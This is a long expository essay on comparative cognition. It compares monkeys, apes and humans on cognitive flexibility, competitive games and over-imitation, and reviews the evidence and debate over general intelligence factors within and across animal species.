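Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, compared 60 students with 7 rhesus macaques and 22 capuchin monkeys on a computer task. The monkeys moved a cursor with a joystick and the students used arrow keys.

1. Training starts with the squares alone. In its last stage, a striped square, a dotted square and two blank squares appear in random positions. The subject has to select the striped square and then the dotted one. A blue triangle then replaces one of the blank squares, and selecting it completes the trial. Everyone hears a "whoop", and the monkeys also get a banana-flavoured pellet.
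2. In baseline trials, the triangle stays hidden until the subject has selected both squares, so the learned sequence is the only reliable method.
3. In probe trials, the triangle is visible from the start. The subject can go through the squares as before or select the triangle at once, and the reward is the same.

Four students and two capuchins did not get through training. The others each completed 96 baseline and 96 probe trials in a mixed order.

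| | Capuchins | Rhesus macaques | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who completed training | 20 | 7 | 56 |
| Median number of training trials | 2,316 | 1,008 | 56 |
| Used the shortcut in more than 5% of probe trials | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Used it at the first opportunity | 70% | 71% | 2% |
| Used it every time | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 86% | 92% | 97% |

Every monkey had used the shortcut by its eighth probe trial. Among the students who ever used it, the median first use was on the 43rd.

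An earlier and harder version of the task produced an even larger difference. Two of four squares flashed red for 150 milliseconds each, and the subject had to remember them and touch them in order. Pope, Meguerditchian and colleagues, in *Baboons (Papio papio), but not humans, break cognitive set*, gave this version to 15 baboons and 104 people, whom they recruited at a zoo in Atlanta. The baboons used the learned sequence in only 3 of 1,790 probe trials. Nearly half of the people tried the shortcut at least once, but only seven used it in more than half of their probe trials.

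Chimpanzees came somewhere in between. In *Optional-switch cognitive flexibility in primates*, Pope, Fagot and colleagues (2020) tested ten chimpanzees and found large differences, both between individuals and from trial to trial in the same individual. Some touched the first square, as they had learned to, and then went straight to the triangle.

Groups of humans also differ in how often they use the shortcut. At the zoo, children aged seven to ten were more than twice as likely as adults to use it, though more than half of them still did not. This resembles Gopnik's finding that young children sometimes beat adults at problems with an unlikely solution. Pope says in LOJEL's *In the Field* that the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia, were about four times as likely as Americans to switch to the shortcut. Even so, 60% to 70% of the Himba participants never adopted it, and no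 group of humans has come close to matching any of the monkeys.

### Why people keep to the rule

These results may not show that monkeys are more flexible, since people might ignore the triangle because they think they are supposed to. In *Differences in Cognitive Flexibility Within the Primate Lineage and Across Human Cultures*, Pope (2018) asked some early participants whether they had considered touching the triangle directly, and one replied, "I thought it was a trap". She also tracked people's eye movements and found that they saw the triangle but did not use it until their idea of what the task allowed had changed.

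When experimenters told students not to be afraid to try something new, half of them still used the learned sequence. After watching a video of the shortcut, about 30% still did. Most people can therefore take the shortcut once they know about it, but a wish to follow instructions cannot explain why the rest do not.

Schooling may encourage the habit by teaching pupils to repeat a method and look for a single correct answer. The Himba result fits this, since traditional Himba have almost no formal education, according to KQED's *Why the Semi-Nomadic Himba Are So Good at Thinking Outside the Box* (2019). But they also live in a much less predictable environment than Americans do, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

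The shortcut was also worth less to the students. All three species were almost perfect on probe trials, so the average accuracies in the table imply that capuchins got only about 72% of baseline trials right, compared with about 94% for students. A capuchin could therefore expect roughly 28 more pellets per hundred trials by taking the shortcut, while a student could expect about six more whoops and received course credit regardless of performance. The shortcut also saved students time. Only 13% of them had used it in more than 5% of probe trials by the end of the first quarter of the test, but 39% had by the end, either because saving time grew more attractive or perhaps because they got bored.

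Watzek and colleagues first suspected that monkeys took the shortcut because of working memory, since a monkey that struggles to remember two flashed squares has a good reason to prefer a triangle it can see. They therefore left the squares on the screen, but the monkeys still took the shortcut, and people took it more often than in the harder version. Watzek and colleagues now think that humans learn the rule more firmly because they can put it into words after a few trials. The students made more errors with the learned sequence just after using the shortcut, but the monkeys did not, which suggests that people had to make an effort to return to the rule. However, the number of training trials individuals needed had no significant effect on how often they used the shortcut. If fast learning produced rigid rules, we might have expected the fastest learners to use it least.

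The monkeys' success may not require much flexibility either. In the last stage of training, the pellet came straight after the triangle. An animal that had only learned to connect the triangle with food would touch it as soon as it appeared and pass the test without noticing that it had found a better method. Pope similarly proposes that baboons treat each step separately while people treat the sequence as a whole. Her chimpanzees may have had extra help. Five of the ten avoided the triangle when it first appeared in training, so she cleared everything else off the screen until they touched it consistently. This gave them practice in going straight to a triangle, though only after selecting both squares.

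If the shortcut task measured part of general intelligence, people who did well on other cognitive tests should tend to use the shortcut more. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Watzek and colleagues describe a study of arithmetic problems in which people with more working memory were more likely to persist with a complicated learned rule, while people with less were better at switching to a simple one. Working memory correlates strongly with g in humans, so a test that favours people with less of it would be an odd measure of intelligence. Nobody seems to have checked whether the people who persisted with the complicated rule would also ignore the triangle in the shortcut task.

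### When switching is compulsory

Unlike the shortcut task, most tests of flexibility require switching, and monkeys have a more mixed record on these. In *Rapid cognitive flexibility of rhesus macaques performing psychophysical task-switching*, Avdagic, Jensen and colleagues (2013) trained three macaques to touch circles in order of size on a red background and in order of brightness on a blue one. The background changed at random between trials. People slow down after switches like this, even after tens of thousands of practice trials.

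The macaques showed no consistent delay after a switch. In the first phase, two of them were 6% to 7% slower. In the second phase, the only significant effect was that one was 6% faster. But the irrelevant feature kept distracting them. When they should have chosen by size, they often touched the circle that came first in brightness, even after long training. Gijsbert Stoet and Lawrence Snyder had also found earlier that macaques switched quickly but remained distracted by the irrelevant feature, while the people they tested could ignore it.

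Caselli and Chelazzi (2011), in *Does the Macaque Monkey Provide a Good Model*, dispute the first half of this finding. They had two macaques and eight people turn a lever one way or the other according to a bar's colour or tilt. After a switch between colour and tilt, the error rate rose by 3.2 percentage points in people and by 4.3 and 5.6 points in the two monkeys. Avdagic and colleagues object that Caselli and Chelazzi do not report how many training trials their monkeys had, and that they averaged reaction times in a way that a few slow responses could distort. The criticism of the reaction times is fair, but the effect of switching on the monkeys was clearer in their errors.

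Both sides find strong interference in monkeys. When colour and tilt called for opposite responses in Caselli and Chelazzi's task, the error rate rose by 2.6 percentage points in people and by 18.5 and 27.3 points in the monkeys. Pope suggests that greater flexibility comes with greater distractibility. A monkey that holds each rule loosely can switch quickly, but for the same reason the wrong rule keeps influencing what it does. In most everyday situations this would do more harm than good, since irrelevant information is nearly always present and the rules do not change every few seconds.

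Language may cause the human delay. Avdagic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who heard the rules at the start slowed down when switching, while people who learned the task only by doing it did not. A third group heard the rules halfway through and began to slow down only then, although they later said they had not consciously used the rules. People can therefore switch as smoothly as macaques if they learn the task without words, as macaques have to. This also supports the idea that students ignore the triangle because they have put the rule into words.

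Humans discover a new rule for themselves much faster than macaques do. In *Assessing cognitive flexibility in humans and rhesus macaques* (2022), 25 people and 11 macaques chose on each trial among four items that differed in shape, colour and the direction a cloud of dots moved. Only one shape, colour or direction, such as yellow, earned a reward. Once the subject was choosing correctly, the rule changed without warning. People needed about 5 touches to reach an 80% chance of choosing correctly, and macaques needed about 151.

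That difference exaggerates the gap in flexibility, because the task also measures how fast subjects learn, and only the people had written instructions and a cash bonus for good performance. In many rounds, the macaques also showed little sign of having found the rule. The task moved on after eight correct choices in ten trials. A simulated player choosing at random reached that mark in about 50 trials, while the macaques typically took 41 and the people 10. Still, a species that was more flexible in general should not have done so badly.

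Apes and monkeys can also be inflexible. Pope cites experiments in which chimpanzees persisted with a learned method even after being shown a more efficient one. Russell, Buckley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairly flexible*, note that captive primates tend to form habits in experiments, though some researchers attribute this to apparatus whose workings the animals could not understand. McGonigle, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual response patterns in rhesus macaque attentional set shifting*, found that experienced macaques needed more trials to learn a new rule when it depended on a different feature than when it depended on the same one. They had got used to attending to one feature, much as the students had got used to selecting squares.

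Flexibility may not be a single ability. In *Cultural variation in cognitive flexibility*, Legare, Dale and colleagues (2018) tested children in the United States and South Africa, and they say it is unclear whether flexibility is a single trait or depends on the task and on a child's experience. If it is several abilities, macaques could be better than humans at one and worse at the others.

### Chimpanzees in a guessing game

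One experiment suggests that chimpanzees may also be more rational than people, in the game theorist's sense of the word. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play against each other on touch screens. Each player chose Left or Right without knowing the other's choice. The Matcher won if the choices were the same, and the Mismatcher won if they differed. In two of the three games, the Matcher got a larger reward for matching on one side than on the other.

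Game theory predicts how often each player will choose each side if both play well. The payoffs below are made up, but they give the same predictions as those in the third game.

| | Mismatcher chooses Left | Mismatcher chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher chooses Left | Matcher gets 4 | Mismatcher gets 2 |
| Matcher chooses Right | Mismatcher gets 2 | Matcher gets 1 |

Each player can exploit a predictable opponent. If the Matcher always went for the prize of 4, the Mismatcher would always choose Right and win. Both therefore have to mix their choices, and their strategies are stable only when neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. To find it, let q be the probability that the Mismatcher chooses Right.

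- The Matcher expects 4 × (1 − q) from Left and 1 × q from Right.
- These are equal when 4 − 4q = q, so q = 0.8.

Now let p be the probability that the Matcher chooses Right.

- The Mismatcher expects 2 × p from Left and 2 × (1 − p) from Right.
- These are equal when p = 0.5.

So the Matcher should choose each side half the time, even though the prize on one side is four times as large, and the Mismatcher should choose Right 80% of the time. If the Matcher's larger prize were 3 instead of 4, the Mismatcher should choose Right 75% of the time, and the Matcher should still choose each side half the time. Changing one player's prize should therefore change only the other player's behaviour, which most people find surprising.

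The chimpanzees came very close to this. Across the three games, theory predicted that Mismatchers would choose Right 50%, 75% and 80% of the time, and they chose it 50%, 73% and 79% of the time. Two groups of people, in Japan and at Bossou in Guinea, played the third game and were 13.5 percentage points away from the predictions on average, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees.

The chimpanzees played many more rounds than the people, but Martin and colleagues found the same difference when they compared 400 rounds from each species. Motivation does not explain it either, since the people in Japan had no money at stake and those at Bossou had a strong incentive, yet both groups played alike. The chimpanzees did have long experience of touch screens, and they played two games that the people did not. They also played against their own mothers or children, which Martin and colleagues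 argue should have made them less competitive, and so further from equilibrium.

None of the players could have worked out the equilibrium in advance, because the Mismatcher's 80% depends on the Matcher's prizes and no player knew the other's prizes at the start. They could reach it only by adjusting to results, which does not require insight into the other player's mind. If a Mismatcher chooses Left too often, the Matcher wins more prizes of 4 and so chooses Left more often. The Mismatcher then does better by choosing Right and shifts back toward it. Two players who repeat whatever has recently won them prizes can correct each other, and their average choices may stay near the equilibrium.

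The statistical analysis fits such an account. It models players as forming expectations from their opponent's past choices, and in it chimpanzees responded more strongly than people to recent choices. That result excludes a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which a player pressed one side almost all the time. These sessions hardly affect the overall averages, so a good average can include some bad play. A player who strictly alternated would also choose Right exactly half the time, but any attentive opponent would win against that player.

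Playing closer to equilibrium doesn't necessarily win more, either. If the Mismatcher in the table chooses Right 80% of the time, the Matcher earns an average of 0.8 per round whichever side it chooses. If the Mismatcher chooses Right only 65% of the time, a clever Matcher should abandon the equilibrium and always choose Left, which earns an average of 4 × 0.35, or 1.4 per round. Equilibrium play protects a player from a clever opponent but doesn't exploit a weak one. Since no chimpanzee played against a person, we don't know which species would have won.

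A real chimpanzee advantage is still plausible. Wild chimpanzees compete constantly for rank, and Martin and colleagues suggest that young chimpanzees keep practising competition while human children turn to cooperation and talk. Matsuzawa, one of the researchers, also sees the result as support for his idea that humans gave up some abilities for language. But reward learning, which many animals share, can explain the chimpanzees' choices without any such history. We would then need to explain why people learn less well from rewards in this game. They may look for patterns in their opponent's play and form theories about it, which would add noise to their choices if there were no pattern to find.

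### Copying useless actions

Humans do worse than chimpanzees in another way that looks irrational. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstration included actions that did nothing to release the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied these actions. When it was transparent and the chimpanzees could see that the actions were useless, they left them out. The children copied everything in both cases.

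Psychologists call this over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that it occurs across human cultures and that bonobos and orangutans, like chimpanzees, leave out the actions they identify as irrelevant. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

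Participants might copy useless actions because they think the experimenter wants them to. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tests this with people who did not know they were in an experiment. Of 100 who watched somebody else use the apparatus, 84 performed some or all of the useless actions, compared with only 18 of 121 who saw no demonstration. Pleasing an experimenter therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Nor do people copy because they cannot find a better method, since most of those who saw no demonstration skipped the useless actions. Some psychologists think children copy because watching an adult do something on purpose convinces them it must be necessary. Others give more weight to social motives, such as wanting to do things the way other people do.

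The usual defence of over-imitation is that it makes culture possible. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes the argument that faithful copying lets children quickly acquire knowledge whose purpose they cannot see, such as rituals and conventions. Faithful copying often helps with practical skills for the same reason. Somebody learning to cook dried kidney beans may see no reason to boil them hard before simmering them, but the boiling destroys a toxin, and a cook who skipped it might make everyone ill. Copying a few pointless actions does little harm by comparison, and a species that copies faithfully can preserve methods that no individual could have invented.

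This shows why the habit could be useful, but not that it evolved for that purpose. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* points out that other animals might fail to accumulate culture as humans do because of limits on what they can represent in their minds, rather than because of how they copy. Copying is also not sensible in every case, since the chimpanzees' method is better when the box is transparent.

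### Ability, habit or test

If a person loses to an animal because of a habit, rather than because they lack the ability, they should improve when someone explains the task or removes the cause of the habit. By this standard, over-imitation is a habit, since people who see no demonstration usually skip the useless actions. Ignoring the shortcut is also mostly a habit, because most people change their behaviour after watching a video, although the test exaggerates the difference between people and animals because people have so little to gain. The delay after a switch depends on how people learned the task, and the macaques' greater speed comes with more errors.

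The guessing game is the task most likely to show an ability in which chimpanzees surpass humans. Nobody has found an instruction that brings people closer to equilibrium in the game, and people deviate by similar amounts in other experiments, including some with more money at stake. But this ability may be only quick adjustment to an opponent's recent choices, and results from a few related chimpanzees are not enough to show that the species has it.

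The human habits of putting rules into words and copying other people also bear on whether general intelligence exists, because they help people learn almost anything, from arithmetic to cooking. They sometimes lead people to miss a triangle or tap a box for no reason, but a method of learning can work for a great many tasks without being the best one for each.

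## Whether abilities rise and fall together in other primates

Psychologists infer g from correlations between people's test scores, and those correlations can't show whether chimpanzees or monkeys have a g of their own. To find out, researchers have to give many animals many different tasks and see whether the same individuals keep doing well. If chimpanzees don't show this pattern, Ayumu's scores can't reflect a chimpanzee g, and it makes no sense to ask how far ahead of chimpanzees humans are in g.

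### Tamarins and chimpanzees

Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. In the A-not-B task, a monkey saw food go behind barrier A five times in a row and then behind barrier B, so it had to resist reaching behind A again. In reversal learning, an animal learns which of two options earns food, and then the experimenter swaps them. Another task measured how quickly a monkey could grab a swinging raisin. The table gives the loadings of six tasks on a general factor.

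| Task | Loading | Share of variance due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| A-not-B | 0.54 | 29% |
| Reaching round a transparent barrier | 0.45 | 20% |
| Reversal learning | 0.42 | 18% |
| Telling numbers apart | 0.35 | 12% |
| Retrieving a hidden reward | 0.29 | 8% |
| Grabbing a swinging raisin | 0.25 | 6% |

The general factor accounted for an average of about 13% of the variance across the 11 tasks, compared with around 40% in people. Two tasks with the average loading of 0.35 would correlate at only about 0.12.

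The loadings are all positive, but they had to be, because Banerjee and colleagues calculated each one as the square root of a share of variance. Their other result is better evidence for a general factor. The monkeys' estimated levels of the factor correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this accuracy is automatic, since the estimates came from the same scores, but only about 2% of 10,000 sets of random scores gave a better result. Tamarins therefore probably have a weak general factor, but a sample of 22 is too small to establish its size.

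Two teams tested chimpanzees with versions of the same battery and reached opposite conclusions. The battery has 16 tasks, some about the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and some about the social world, such as following a pointing hand. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues, 2010) analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 of the tasks. Neither species had a single general factor, though both had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which mixed physical and social tasks, while the children had separate physical and social factors.

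The children's result makes the chimpanzees' result hard to interpret. Psychologists have repeatedly found g in humans, so a battery that misses it in children could also miss it in chimpanzees. Burkart and colleagues point out that scores on some of the tasks hardly varied, and a task that nearly everyone passes cannot correlate strongly with other tasks. Alternatively, g may still be weak in two-year-olds, as mutualism would predict.

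In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. Burkart and colleagues report that its heritability was about 53%, meaning that roughly half of the variation in the factor among these chimpanzees was associated with genetic differences. When 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later, the results were similar. However, the tasks' loadings on the factor ranged from 0.05 to 0.61, so some tasks were almost unrelated to it.

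The two teams may disagree partly because of their statistical methods. The first factor is the single dimension that captures the most variation across all the tests. Analysts often then rotate the factors, redistributing the variation so that each factor matches its own cluster of tests. This tends to split a general factor, or g, into several narrower ones. In Hopkins's data, g appeared before rotation but not after. Herrmann and colleagues had assigned the tasks to domains in advance, which can also hide a general factor. Burkart and colleagues recommend leaving factors unrotated when looking for g. This is reasonable, but the unrotated first factor is calculated to be as general as possible, so whether researchers find g depends partly on the method they choose.

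Differences in upbringing could also hide a g that chimpanzees have. Only chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool. If one chimpanzee has spent years using sticks and another watching human gestures, each will beat the other at its own speciality, even if both acquired their skills through the same general ability to learn.

### What a first factor shows

The evidence for g looks firmer in mice. In the usual test battery, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, tell odours apart and find its way in two kinds of maze. Burkart and colleagues report that a general factor typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in rodents, which they describe as similar to the 40% found in humans.

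The comparison is misleading, because this share depends on how many tests there are. Many animal studies use principal component analysis, which summarises scores by components that work much like factors. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the first component explains:

share of variance = (1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of tests

| Correlation between tests | Share with 5 tests | Share with 12 tests |
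|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 52% | 45% |

With five unrelated tests, the first component would still explain 20% of the variance, and for it to explain 35%, the average correlation between the tests needs to be less than 0.2. Human batteries often have a dozen tests, and for the first component to explain 40% of the variance in a battery that size, the average correlation needs to be about 0.35.

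In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between cognitive measures in animals and found an average correlation of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. They also complain that researchers still rely mostly on methods that reduce many scores to a few factors, since these methods can give spurious results when applied incorrectly.

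Small samples add to the problem. In a study of New Zealand robins, 16 birds did six tasks, and a general factor explained 34% of the variance. With so few birds, even six unrelated tasks would by chance produce a first component explaining about a third of the variance on average. The direction of the loadings is more informative than the share of variance explained. If the tasks were unrelated, all six would load in the same direction in only one of 32 studies.

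But noisy scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variance in every test were noise, scores for two abilities that correlated at 0.37 would correlate at only 0.185. Animal tests often consist of only a few trials and are probably noisier than human ones, so the difference in the strength of g between humans and other animals may be smaller than it appears.

Correlations between tasks can also come from something other than cognition. In experiments on marmosets and tamarins, females have outperformed males at problem solving, but they are also more interested in food, while males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers controlled for attention to the task, the males did just as well. Similarly, an animal that is hungrier or calmer than others could outperform them on a whole battery of tests. In mice, researchers have found that neither fear, physical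 fitness nor general activity explained the general factor. According to Burkart and colleagues, nobody had made similar checks in primates by 2017.

### One kind of learning behind several tests

Even a real general factor may reflect something simpler than reasoning. Most animal tests reward the right choice with food, so an animal that quickly learns to link a choice with a reward will do well at many of them. This is associative learning, which almost all animals can do. If some individuals were faster at it than others, a set of tests using mazes, odours and colours would yield a general factor even if none of the animals could reason.

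For example, van Horik, Langley and colleagues tested up to 187 pheasants on four similar tasks in which a bird had to learn which of two colours earned a reward. They measured how quickly each bird learned and how quickly it adjusted when the rewarded colour changed. Individual birds' scores were strongly positively correlated. Because the tasks were so similar, we would expect this correlation from associative learning alone. A more varied set of tasks would produce the same correlation if they all depended on associative learning, but the cause would be less obvious.

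The result would still be relevant to general intelligence, because associative learning works for colours, sounds and places alike, which makes it an all-purpose mechanism in the sense of the first section. But a factor that came from associative learning would reveal little about the ability to reason, which is what most people mean when they call an animal intelligent. Better tests would include problems that an animal can solve on the first attempt, before it has had any rewards to learn from. Mice again provide some evidence, since those with higher g were better at working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item meant.

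Researchers have also found general factors in species only distantly related to primates. Among 68 border collies, g explained 17% of the variation in performance, though four of the six tasks involved getting round a barrier. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, devised a test battery for pigeons because researchers often give pigeons, humans and other primates similar tasks. If pigeons have a g, having one does not make a species especially clever. Cleaner fish may be an exception, because a 2022 study of wild-caught fish concluded that they had no general factor. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023) reanalysed those data in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*.

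### Species that do better at most things

The evidence is stronger for G, the factor computed from differences between species. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published experiments that tested 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, on nine kinds of task. When they compared two groups on a task, the one with the higher G did better about 85% of the time. Great apes did better overall than all the other groups, and G was correlated with brain size.

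Simon Reader and colleagues used observations instead of experiments. For 62 primate species, they counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food, such as nuts from shells. One factor explained 65% of the variance. By the formula above, this means the five measures have an average correlation of about 0.56, roughly three times what Poirier and colleagues found among individual animals. The correlation is higher partly because a species' average is less noisy than one animal's score.

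Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, analysed the same kinds of report and found a factor that explained almost 62% of the variance. They used largely the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. They also found that abilities with higher loadings on G differed more between species and had evolved faster, and concluded that natural selection on primate intelligence had acted mainly on G.

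In a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, David Shuker, Louise Barrett and others give several reasons to distrust these counts. Suppose individuals of two species innovate, use tools and deceive equally often, but one species lives in groups of 5 and the other in groups of 50. A researcher who watched one group of each for a hundred hours would see about ten times as much of all three behaviours in the larger group. The species would then appear to differ in G when they differed only in group size. Diet and group size are also linked. Leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups and have less need to use tools or extract hidden food, so separate adaptations for diet and social life could evolve in parallel. The five behaviours also may not be five separate abilities, since using a stick to get at insects is both tool use and extracting hidden food.

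These are good objections to the counts, but they don't explain why Reader's G agrees with Deaner's, which came from experiments on captive animals. Deaner's G also correlates with results from a separate set of experiments on self-control, with about two-thirds of the variance shared across 11 species. Group size in the wild could hardly have biased both sets of experiments.

The main contrary evidence comes from Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, who reanalysed scores from 99 animals of seven species on 17 tasks. The species were the four great apes, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The tasks covered four domains:

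- Inhibition tasks included taking a detour to food instead of reaching straight for it through a transparent panel.
- Memory tasks required an animal to find food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes.
- Transposition tasks required it to keep track of food while the experimenter moved the cups around.
- Support tasks required it to pull the cloth or string that had food on it and ignore one that did not.

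Orangutans were especially good at inhibition and spider monkeys at support. If G explained everything, a species that did well in one domain would do equally well in the others. Great apes did not outperform monkeys overall. Species differences that held across all the domains explained 17% of the variance, differences specific to a domain explained another 17%, and the remaining 66% was error.

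Burkart and colleagues count this study among those that found no G, which overstates the result. Amici and colleagues say they would interpret the differences that held across domains as G, though they add that skills needed in every task, such as working memory, could also have produced them. Their study suggests that general and domain-specific differences matter about equally.

Amici and colleagues found a smaller G than Deaner did, but they compared a narrower range of species, most of which score highly on Deaner's measure. G should explain less among species with similar levels of it, just as height predicts weight less well among six-year-olds than among children of all ages. The choice of tasks may also matter. They note that Deaner included tool use, at which great apes excel, but almost no tests of inhibition.

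Differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4% of the variance, but the study could hardly have detected them, because each animal had only one to three trials on several tasks. If one ape finds hidden food 80% of the time and another 60%, and each has a single trial, the better ape will outscore the other only 32% of the time, and they will tie 56% of the time. With so few trials, g could exist within each of these species without showing up.

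### Do other vertebrates differ in intelligence at all?

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in kind or amount. He accepted that some species do better on tests but argued that this might be due to contextual variables, such as how hungry the animals are or how clearly they see the test objects. He thought we should assume that the species are equally intelligent until experimenters have ruled these variables out. If he was right, G measures how well a species is suited to laboratory tests.

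Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree with him about differences in the kind of intelligence but not about differences in the amount. They propose that species differ mainly in how much an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables. On this view, an intelligent species can solve a problem in almost any version of a test, while a less intelligent one can solve it only when the experimenter gets the conditions right. This comes close to defining intelligence as breadth, since it credits an animal for coping with many situations.

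Macphail's hypothesis is hard to refute because nobody can rule out every contextual variable. Burkart and colleagues suggest that reversal learning partly avoids the problem. An animal that sees the objects poorly may take longer to learn which one earns food, but the experimenter reverses the reward only after the animal has reached a fixed standard. In marmosets, the time needed to reach that standard did not predict performance after the reversal. Reversal learning was also the task most closely linked to G in Deaner's study, so poor eyesight or clumsy hands are unlikely to explain all of G. Shuker and colleagues are less confident that reversal learning avoids these influences. They point out that primates with sharper depth vision and more skilful hands also tend to have larger brains, which would make a sensory or manual advantage look like a cognitive one.

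### Children compared with apes

Macphail's hypothesis concerned only non-human animals, so it leaves open whether humans are ahead in general or only in particular abilities. Esther Herrmann and colleagues introduced their test battery in 2007 and gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did better than both groups of apes.

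If humans simply had more of a general ability, the children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concluded that humans share many skills with other apes but have evolved special skills for dealing with other people. However, the experimenters were human, so only the apes had to understand another species in the social tasks, which weakens the comparison.

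The children's age also matters. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems too, so the children's lead must spread to those problems as they grow up. A special talent for learning from others could explain this, because others can teach a child about quantities and tools as well as about people. The human lead could then be specialized at age two and general by adulthood. Cantlon and Piantadosi, who attribute the lead to a general increase in information capacity, could reply that toddlers have not yet reached full capacity. The 2007 results fit both accounts. Comparing apes with older children on the same tasks could distinguish the accounts only if some of the children had grown up with much less teaching.

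In another commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Michael Woodley of Menie, Heitor Fernandes and others used scores from the same battery to test the prediction from the third section that a gap due to g would be proportional to each task's loading. They found that children had a larger lead over chimpanzees on tasks with higher loadings. They then removed the tasks on which the children's scores varied least, one at a time. The correlation grew stronger with each removal and was almost perfect when three tasks were left.

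This is weak evidence, since three unrelated pairs of numbers will correlate at more than 0.95 about one time in ten. Herrmann and colleagues also found different factors in children and chimpanzees, which suggests that the battery lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it does not measure the same abilities in both. A difference between their scores may therefore not reflect a difference in any single ability.

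### Would a general factor need explaining?

Burkart and colleagues use the animal studies to argue that general intelligence is not unique to humans. They reason that if primates had only separate modules, each species would have its own mixture of strengths and no stable G would appear. G would not correlate with brain size either, because specialised skills need little brain tissue. They conclude that the minds of primates and rodents combine modules with domain-general abilities.

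It is then hard to explain how these general abilities evolved. A module solves a problem that the animal is sure to face, whereas a general ability needs brain tissue that uses a lot of energy and helps only if the animal learns something useful. Burkart and colleagues propose social learning as the explanation. A young orangutan that pays attention to whatever its mother handles will mostly learn about things that matter, so the benefit of extra learning ability is more likely to outweigh the energy it uses.

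*An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) argues that g would appear in most animal species whether or not they had general intelligence. Random changes to a complex system usually damage it, so a mutation that affects both memory and attention will usually make both worse. Individuals with more harmful mutations will then do worse on most tests. In the same way, damp can damage a car's lights, radio and starter motor, so faults in these parts tend to occur together even though cars have no general ability. In support, they cite a finding that people score lower on cognitive tests when more of their genome consists of stretches in which both copies are identical, since this exposes harmful mutations that a normal copy would mask.

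They do not think harmful mutations could explain G. It might come from differences between species in brain size or in the quality of connections between nerve cells, which could affect many separate abilities at once. They also reject the claim, reported by Burkart and colleagues, that selection has recently acted most strongly on the most heritable abilities. Other things being equal, selection reduces genetic variation, so strong recent selection should lower heritability.

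Franck Ramus, also commenting on Burkart and colleagues, denies there is a puzzle. Each gene active in the brain typically influences several brain functions, each function influences several abilities, and each ability influences several tests. Positive correlations should therefore appear even in an entirely modular mind. Unlike Arden and Zietsch, he applies this kind of reasoning to G as well. As two populations become separate species, each gene that changes will affect several abilities, so the species will come to differ in many abilities at once.

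But a G factor also requires the abilities to change in the same direction. Harmful mutations mostly do this, but natural selection can favour a gene that improves one ability at the expense of another. Such genes would give species different strengths instead of making one better at nearly everything. So Ramus's argument explains g better than it explains G.

Shuker and his co-authors object that Burkart and colleagues treat a statistical pattern as if it were a mechanism in the mind. They say nobody can define this mechanism except by the correlations that are supposed to be evidence for it, and that the theory therefore does not help explain how cognition evolved.

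In their response, Burkart and colleagues point out that their critics contradict one another. Some expect g in every animal with a nervous system, while others doubt that any non-human species has it. They say they had hoped to avoid arguing over what g represents, and that finding correlations is only a first step. The next is to ask whether g predicts what general intelligence should produce, such as applying a solution from one kind of problem to another. They would also ask whether an ability that evolved for one purpose, like a food-storing bird's memory, helps with others. As we saw, the memory of Clark's nutcracker apparently does not.

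This answers Shuker and his co-authors, because researchers can measure whether an animal transfers a solution without calculating any correlations between tests. It answers Arden and Zietsch less well, since animals with fewer harmful mutations might also be better at transferring solutions. Training would be a better test of their explanation, because practice does not remove mutations. If practising working memory improved unrelated abilities, those abilities would have to share something that practice can change. Burkart and colleagues report that working-memory training raised g in mice, although the results in humans are mixed. When they wrote, nobody had tried this training with other primates, so the general factors in tamarins and chimpanzees could still come from a modular mind.

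## Whether different minds can be ranked on one scale

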